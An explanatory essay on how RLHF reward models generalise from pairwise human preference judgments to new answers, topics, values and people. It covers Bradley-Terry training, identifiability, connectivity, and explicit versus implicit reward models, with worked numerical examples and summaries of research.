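# How reward models generalise from limited value judgments to new cases and new people

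## Reward models and the new cases they must judge

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which should reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges, because people can compare tens of thousands of answers, but training a chatbot requires scoring far more text than any team could read. A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on how well it generalises from the cases people have judged to cases nobody has judged. It must often score these new cases on behalf of people who gave no judgments.

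Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version November 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer, developers also train directly on the result. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, for style, tone and preferences that people find hard to put into words.

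### From comparisons to a score

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the team built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and gave them prompts mainly from users of OpenAI's models. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, and each pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the one the person preferred. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The team used 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and more than 96% of the project's data was in English. Other teams show two answers side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale,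 from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

The network itself starts out as a language model. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. To get a reward model, developers remove the final layer and put in its place a layer with a single output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as

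$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h_{x,y}$ the hidden representation of the two together, and $u$ a list of weights. The reward is the sum of the numbers in $h_{x,y}$, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts both $u$ and the language model underneath.

Nobody gives the network correct rewards to imitate. It gets only choices, and a statistical assumption has to connect choices to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing one answer over another depend on the difference between their rewards:

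$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1, and equal rewards give one half. Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. It minimises the average, over all pairs with a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, of the loss

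$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person picks the better answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks that answer and 1.31 if they pick the other. Widening the gap between the rewards would shrink the smaller loss and raise the larger one. If people choose the better answer 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1, which is how either-or choices can produce graded scores. Rewards of 102 and 101 would fit just as well, since only the difference enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

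Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the starting model, because when training optimises the score too far, the score can keep rising after true quality has stopped improving (overoptimisation). In best-of-n selection, which is simpler, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

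### Preference accuracy and its ceiling

The usual test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it found that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the details of the training run.

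Even a perfect reward model, with exactly the right rewards, would score below 100%, because people sometimes pick the answer with the lower reward. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the person does this 27% of the time, so a perfect model would score 73% on a test made up of such pairs. In general, this noise ceiling is the probability of the more likely choice, averaged over the pairs in the test. That probability is 95% for a reward gap of 3 and 55% for a gap of 0.2, so a test made up of near-ties has a low ceiling.

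Real judgments are noisy in about this way. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. People also disagree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better".

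Such agreement rates are only a lower bound on the ceiling for a reward model's accuracy. If a person picks an answer with probability $p$, two independent judgments agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which never exceeds the ceiling, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For $p=0.73$, the agreement rate is 61% while the ceiling is 73%. An agreement rate of 68% is consistent with a ceiling of 80% if every pair has $p=0.8$, or with a ceiling of 68% if about a third of the pairs are clear-cut and the rest are coin flips. The same arithmetic puts the ceiling for the InstructGPT contractors somewhere between 73% and 84%. Their reward model reached 72.4% accuracy on the contractors who had supplied its training data, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether it was close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

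Differences between people further limit the accuracy of a pooled reward model, meaning one trained on everybody's judgments without distinguishing who made them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an audience in which 51% prefer one answer and 49% the other. Scoring each answer the same way for everyone can match the preferences of only 51% of these people, while a model given information about who is asking could in principle match all of them.

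A more basic worry is that the leftover variation may not be random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer without holding any view, or form a preference on the spot based on the wording or the order of the options. These effects can bias answers in one direction, and a reward model then learns the bias as if it were a value. In their analysis of rating data, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The problem is worst for contested, value-laden questions, where developers would most like to know what people think.

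### Four kinds of new case

The easiest new case for a reward model is a new answer to a familiar prompt. For example, contractors might have compared two explanations of photosynthesis for a ten-year-old, and the reward model must score a third. Reinforcement learning produces this situation constantly. Most of the answers that the InstructGPT contractors compared came from the language model before reinforcement learning, which was meant to change how the model answers. Barreto and colleagues deliberately created a similar mismatch by training on one public collection of answers and then scoring 40 new answers per prompt from two other language models.

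A new topic or language changes the prompt as well. A reward model whose training prompts were almost all in English may have to score a reply in Hindi, and one trained on general conversation may have to score code. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat data and measured their accuracy on paraphrased answers, translated answers, mathematics problems and code.

The judgments may also leave some values untested. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that speaks to their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model that supplies the candidate answers hardly ever writes the religious reply, no pair contains both, and more judgments of the same sort will not reveal who prefers which. This gap can arise even when the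 prompt, the language and the person are all familiar, and it is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values.

The last kind of new case is a new person. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the training groups. The loss was small, but the test was mild because the held-out contractors had passed the same selection and worked on the same project under the same instructions. A retired farmer in another country might differ much more from the training group.

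Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user from inter-user generalisation. Intra-user generalisation means predicting new choices well for people whose judgments were in the training data. Inter-user generalisation means predicting choices well for anyone in the population, including people who supplied no training judgments. Both require a low expected loss from a predictor $c(h,x,y,y')$, where $h$ stands for the person. The intra-user version averages the loss over the people in the training data, and the inter-user version averages it over the whole population. New answers, topics and values can all arise for someone in the training data, so a model can do well on them without any inter-user generalisation.

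Barreto and colleagues argue that a pooled reward model achieves neither on this definition, because its prediction is the same for every $h$. The 69.6% for InstructGPT measures how well an average judgment fits new people, not how well the model predicts where each of them differs from the average. If an unseen user later supplies a few judgments, some methods use them to adapt the model to that person.

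### Interpolation and extrapolation

How far a new case lies from the judged ones is separate from what kind of case it is. Interpolation usually means prediction inside the region that the training data covers, and extrapolation means prediction outside it. This region is easy to define for a single measurement, such as length. If the training answers run from 50 to 500 words, an answer of 300 words is inside and one of 2,000 is outside. With hundreds of measurements, the region is harder to define, and researchers use two definitions that do not agree.

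One definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation when the new point falls inside the hull. The other definition uses the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of cases that the process behind the training data can produce. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction outside that set. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compare the two definitions in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* and note that they are not fully compatible. If the training data forms a ring, the centre is inside the hull but outside the support. Conversely, a new example from the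 same source is inside the support by definition but can fall outside the hull of the examples drawn so far.

Balestriero and colleagues show that this opposite case is the normal one in high dimensions. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of $N$ earlier points goes to zero unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about 11 trillion for $d=100$. This happens because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so almost every new point lies beyond the earlier ones in some direction.

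Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They took the internal representations that a trained image network computes for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and kept a random subset of the 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. Image networks still classify such test images well. The researchers conclude that these networks almost always extrapolate, and that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the prediction will be right.

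Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. Compressing the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to eight dimensions, and sometimes to four, preserved their accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Whether a network counts as extrapolating therefore depends on the space in which one draws the hull. Both sides agree that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, which is the point that matters for reward models. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, closeness to training examples was a better guide.

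From here on, a case counts as interpolation if it falls within the support of the training distribution, and as extrapolation otherwise. The hull definition would label almost every case extrapolation, even another English question from the same users with another answer from the same model, so it cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. Developers can often apply the support definition by asking whether the way they collected judgments could have produced the case.

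"Support" has to be read loosely here, because a language model that samples its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so on a strict reading hardly anything would lie outside the support. In practice, a kind of case is covered if it turned up in training with any real frequency, which is a matter of degree. The InstructGPT data, for example, included a few non-English prompts, so other languages were barely covered. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. If legal questions go from 5% of prompts to 50%, the distribution has shifted, even though the training data still covers every kind of question being asked.

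The same test applies to people and values. Predicting the judgments of a new contractor from the same pool is interpolation. Predicting those of a user from a community where nobody collected judgments may be extrapolation, even if the prompt appears word for word in the training data. The choice between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving person is outside the support of the training data if the candidate answers never included both, no matter how many people judged those answers.

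## What a set of comparisons settles and what it leaves open

Even if people judged every collected pair so many times that developers knew each choice probability exactly, many different reward functions would fit those probabilities equally well. A reply that never appears in any preference pair is an extreme case of this limit. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value of it fits the data. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on those differences.

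*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the arbitrary constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a medical question and subtracting 3 from every answer to a request for a poem changes none of the predicted choices, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. These shifts don't change which answer best-of-n selection picks. They also don't change which language model is best in reinforcement learning that maximises average reward minus a penalty, because they change the average by the same amount for every model. But a rule such as "reject any answer that scores below zero" has no basis in the comparisons.

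### Four answers and a missing link

Suppose people compare four answers to one prompt, but only in two pairs. They choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, so the reward gaps are 1 and 2. Setting B's reward to 0 makes A's reward 1. D's reward can then be any number $t$, and the rewards will fit the judgments perfectly as long as C's is $t+2$. C would beat A with probability 73% if $t=0$, but A would beat C with probability 98% if $t=-5$.

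One more comparison determines $t$. If people split evenly between B and D, then $t=0$. Comparing A with C, A with D or B with C would work just as well, because each links the two pairs.

*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on the strength of preferences, restates the classical condition for fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a fixed list of items. However the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Without wins in both directions, there is no finite best fit. If the only comparison is a win for A over B, for example, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Preference datasets often hold a single judgment per pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give useless rewards unless something else linked the answers.

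### How shared features fill in unjudged pairs

A reward model links the rewards of different answers by computing them from features that many answers share. Suppose the four answers explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of examples and the number of technical terms.

| Answer | Examples | Technical terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
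| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A and B differ by one example, so their gap of 1 gives each example a weight of 1. C and D differ by two technical terms, so their gap of 2 gives each term a weight of −1. A has two more examples and one more term than C, which puts A ahead by $2-1=1$. The model predicts that people will choose A over C 73% of the time, though nobody compared them.

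This prediction assumes that the two features capture everything people care about. The same weights imply that people would choose B over D 88% of the time, so if they split evenly, the assumption is wrong.

A missing feature can also go completely unnoticed. Suppose A and B are told as stories and C and D are not. Storytelling cancels out within each pair, so its weight $w$ could be anything, and A's lead over C is really $1+w$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state the general rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that change a reward difference, so the feature differences in the data must span the whole feature space to identify all the weights. The hidden representation of LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 dimensions, so identifying all the weights of a linear reward on top of it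 takes at least 4,096 independent comparisons. Developers usually train the features too, and networks that fit the same pairs can then disagree on other inputs.

*ResponseRank* gives a dataset-scale example in which people compare poems only with poems and code only with code. The data then give no grounds for comparing a poem with a program. This would matter for a request to explain recursion, which a model could answer with either a poem or a program.

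### What the reward means when Bradley-Terry fails

The examples so far have assumed that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop that assumption in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They start from the probability that one answer is chosen over another, for each prompt and pair of answers. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward can exactly reproduce these probabilities if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come from two independent sources. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of drawing the answer as the chosen one and the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. If somebody produced each chosen answer in a dataset by editing the rejected one, the answers are not independent and the model may not fit.

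When no reward can reproduce the probabilities, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. The same preferences can therefore produce different rewards depending on which pairs people compare. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If almost nobody compared A with C, the best fit puts A one point above B and B one point above C. It then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although C usually wins.

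Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on simulated judgments. They trained one model on choices that followed a Bradley-Terry reward and another on altered choices for which that same reward was the best Bradley-Terry approximation. With 131,072 comparisons, both models came close to the same reward. The average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first model and 6.6 for the second. More data can't remove the part of the second error that comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to choices that don't follow one.

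### Margin and connectivity

In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the true reward gap between two answers, $\Delta_{r^*}=r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')$. The model ranks the answers correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough for pairs with large margins.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the test cases:

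$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of reward functions the model can express, and $\Delta f$ is the gap in reward that $f$ gives between the two answers in a training pair. The variance is over test answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The formula selects the two functions that agree most closely on the training pairs relative to their disagreement on the test answers. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two very different reward functions fit the training data almost equally well.

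For a fixed list of $m$ answers, each with its own free reward, $\lambda$ is $m$ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often each pair appears in the data. If the data contain only A–B and C–D, $\lambda$ is 0. Adding B–D and making the three pairs equally common raises it to 0.78. Comparing all six pairs equally often gives 2.67. For a linear reward, $\lambda$ depends on the direction in feature space that the training pairs cover worst relative to the test pairs, which is storytelling in the example above.

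The two quantities meet in a theorem. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot \mathrm{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

Accuracy here means ordering test answers as the true reward does, so noise in the judgments does not lower the highest possible accuracy. $D$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{Comp}$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second is an upper bound on the share of pairs where the estimated gap is off by $k$ or more. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the second term is 5% at $k=1$, accuracy is at least 85%.

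The theorem assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that the model can express the true reward. Its bound is also very loose, because one factor inside $\mathrm{Comp}$ is about 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. The theorem is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting accuracy.

In simulations with 16 items and a small network, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they picked the rejected answers. Connectivity was between 3 and 4 when they sampled roughly evenly, and fell below 0.04 when they picked almost only very bad or very good answers. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected answers to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

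They then turned to real datasets, training a linear reward on the fixed internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They trained each version on 10,000 preference pairs from one of four public datasets and tested all of them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. A strong existing reward model supplied new labels for the test pairs.

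| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, gave larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and their accuracy was about four points lower. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margin and the second-highest connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both a large margin and high connectivity.

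The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Four datasets are too few to separate two causes, and PKU-SafeRLHF did at least as well as HH-RLHF with a quarter of the connectivity. The margins in the table come from the learned rewards, whereas the theorem uses the true ones. The datasets may also reward different things, so even with perfect coverage, a model trained on safety judgments could lose accuracy because its judges had other priorities. Finally, connectivity should equal 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against itself, probably because the measure takes the worst of thousands of directions, estimated from a limited sample. The absolute values are therefore hard to interpret, though the ranking of datasets may still be informative.

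### Different rewards behind the same choices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step, and a person compares stretches of its behaviour by their total reward. If the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover stretches of every length, the choices determine the reward of every possible step. If the person sees only complete runs from the start, some reward can be shifted between steps without changing any comparison, for example by adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting the same amount on leaving it.

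A judge who never makes errors reveals less about rewards than one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 10. An errorless judge reveals only their order, which rewards of 1, 2 and 2.5 fit equally well. With the first set of rewards, a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes is better than the middle one for certain (5.5 on average against 2), while with the second set the middle one is better (2 against 1.75). Bradley-Terry errors show the size of each gap, because the judge errs less often when the gap is larger, but this works only if the errors have exactly the assumed form.

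Except with errorless comparisons, most of this ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment, because all the rewards that fit lead to the same best behaviour. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 3 and −1, so someone who only watches how often a person takes the action can't tell them apart. If the second outcome later becomes certain, the action is worth 1 under one reward and −1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from behaviour in this way are essentially unconstrained wherever the environment's dynamics have changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even a tiny change removes the guarantee. Changing where the agent starts is safe, according to *Misspecification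 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Comparisons avoid this problem if the judge sees the outcomes, but judges of chatbot answers often don't. Someone who prefers an answer recommending a medicine because it usually works hasn't shown how much worse they consider a side effect than a cure. If side effects are more common among new patients, that preference may not hold for them. No comparison constrains the reward of a state that was unreachable during training, so the reward learned for that state depends on the learner's built-in assumptions.

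Comparisons can also fail to identify the separate objectives behind a judgment. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let judges call two options incomparable when, say, one is faster and the other safer. In their linear model, the answers identify the sum of the objectives, but with three or more objectives, infinitely many ways of dividing that sum fit the same judgments.

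### Which comparisons tell most

These results suggest what to ask next. For a linear reward, Liu, Shi and Sun give the information that one comparison adds as

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of choosing the first answer and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split, 0.20 at 73% and 0.05 at 95%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its method on the same intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. But a near-tie between two almost identical answers has a tiny $\Delta\phi$ and adds very little. The best questions set clearly different answers against each other when the model can't yet predict the winner.

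In the photosynthesis example, more judgments of A against B would make the estimate of the weight on examples more precise but would not help estimate the weight on storytelling. Asking people to compare B with C is much more useful, because the two known features predict an exact tie and only B tells a story. The split in people's choices therefore reveals $w$ directly.

Seeking out near-ties has practical drawbacks. People are least consistent on them, as the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. The formula treats this inconsistency as random noise, so if the order or wording of the answers sways people, asking more of these questions could bias the reward. The formula also uses the current estimate of the reward, which may be wrong early on. Liu, Shi and Sun add that nobody has fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks.

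Collecting more varied comparisons may therefore matter more than choosing pairs of closely matched answers. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open. Within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar things open, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to widen the range of prompts and candidate answers. Careful selection from an existing pool can't make up for a kind of answer the pool lacks, such as the religious reply to a grieving person.

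## What a reward model inherits from its language model

A few thousand noisy choices are too few to determine the thousands of weights in a linear reward, yet the linear rewards that Pukdee and colleagues trained still ordered most new pairs correctly. Rewards can generalise this well because the language model, in learning to predict text, has already formed internal features that track qualities people care about. The judgments mainly select and weight these features. Relying on the model's features can also introduce preferences that no judge expressed.

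### How one judgment moves other rewards

Razin and colleagues worked out what a single training step does when only the weights $u$ change and the language model underneath stays fixed. After a judgment that $y^+$ is better than $y^-$, the reward of any other answer $\bar y$ to any prompt $\bar x$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

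Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the answer the person rejected, so surprising judgments have a larger effect. The new answer's reward rises if its representation lines up better with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one.

In the photosynthesis comparison, answer A has one more example than answer B and is otherwise the same. Suppose all rewards start at zero, so that $g=0.5$, and let $\eta=0.2$. A single choice of A over B then raises every answer's reward by 0.1 per example in that answer. An explanation of volcanoes with five examples gains 0.5, although nobody has judged any answer about volcanoes.

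If the weights start at zero, the finished reward is a sum of many such steps:

$$r(\bar x,\bar y)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x_i,y_i^+}-h_{x_i,y_i^-}\big\rangle,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Each training pair in effect raises a new answer's reward if that answer is more similar to the member the judges preferred than to the one they rejected, and lowers it if the reverse is true. The language model determines what counts as similar, so it also affects how the reward model scores qualities the judges never compared. If storytelling has its own direction in the representation and no training pair differs along it, the weight on that direction stays at zero. But if the language model represents stories much as it represents answers rich in examples, and the judges favoured such answers, stories gain reward too.

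Developers usually train the language model too, which adds terms to the formula that are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained the whole network in their experiments, and the results still matched the simpler formula's predictions.

### What the language model already represents

If a language model already represents the useful distinctions, a small output layer on the frozen model should do well, and most of the evidence supports this. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, against 62% for a fully retrained GPT-2, though GPT-2 is a weak baseline because it is a small model from 2019. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear layer on frozen image-and-text representations was enough for a strong reward model.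 *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses linear readouts to label new preference pairs for training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a preferred and a rejected answer had less similar representations than two answers with the same label, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

*OR Else* (2026) describes a counterexample, a small network trained on top of a frozen Llama model with one billion parameters. After three passes through 8,000 pairs, it reached only 60–61% accuracy on those same pairs, so the problem was not generalisation. The language model was small and had been compressed to save memory, so it may not have represented what decided those choices in a form the added network could use.

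The choice of language model affects a reward model's performance even when training updates the whole network. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built reward models from 40 language models using the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size raised the benchmark score by 3% to 14%.

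They also compared reward models built on a single language model at different stages of its training. A reward model built on the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had only learned to predict text scored 72.9 on the benchmark. One built on a version that had also trained on example answers scored 84.2. Accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons barely changed, from 93.9% to 95.3%, but accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 64.7% to 84.9%. A reward model therefore inherits some of what its language model learned from example answers, as well as what it learned from predicting text.

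Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used no human judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They gave raw pretrained models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and had an algorithm label each one true or false. The algorithm favours labels that fit together, meaning the model can predict each label from all the others and no two contradict each other. It starts from a few random labels, keeps every change that improves the fit, and occasionally keeps one that does not.

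The resulting labels matched people's moral verdicts at least 81% of the time in all four models. Asking one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, directly had produced answers barely better than chance. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the method did best on everyday morality, scoring 86% with Llama-3.1-8B and 96% with Mistral-7B. It did worst on utilitarian questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, scoring 60% with both models.

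ETHICS is a fairly easy test. It includes only items on which annotators largely agreed, and the annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The benchmark has also been public since 2020, so some of it may have been in the models' pretraining data. The results are good evidence that pretrained models represent widely shared moral distinctions, but little evidence that they represent contested ones. Alizadeh and colleagues add that the method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the model.

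### Two ways to read a reward from the same network

A language model can also supply a reward without a new output layer. The reward is then the change in an answer's probability since training began:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the trained model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a constant. A model whose reward is defined this way is called an implicit reward model, and the standard kind, which has its own output layer, is called an explicit one. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet they generalise differently.

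Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to score answers that agree with a statement above answers that disagree, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked all the original wordings correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models ranked 100% correctly and the implicit models about 2%, far worse than guessing.

An implicit reward model rewards an answer by making its exact words more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, other words that could have stood in the same place become less probable, including synonyms. For example, making "Yes" more probable may make "Certainly" less probable. Similarly, making a rejected answer less probable can raise the reward of its paraphrases. An explicit reward model uses only the representation of the whole answer, which changes little when the answer is reworded.

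Razin and colleagues then used real preference data and six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
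| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models held up better than implicit ones when the wording changed, though they still lost almost nine points on paraphrased and translated chat answers. They had no advantage when the subject changed. Among models trained on chat, implicit ones did ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than chance on chat and code.

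One earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which checking a route through a network is easy but finding one is hard. The implicit models ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of new cases without ever producing a valid route, so the need to write answers can't be the cause.

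### Values that come with the language model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for the values in ten leading open reward models. They used each model to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

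Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code. Accuracy figures can hide differences like these. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also warns that similar benchmark scores can conceal different specialisations.

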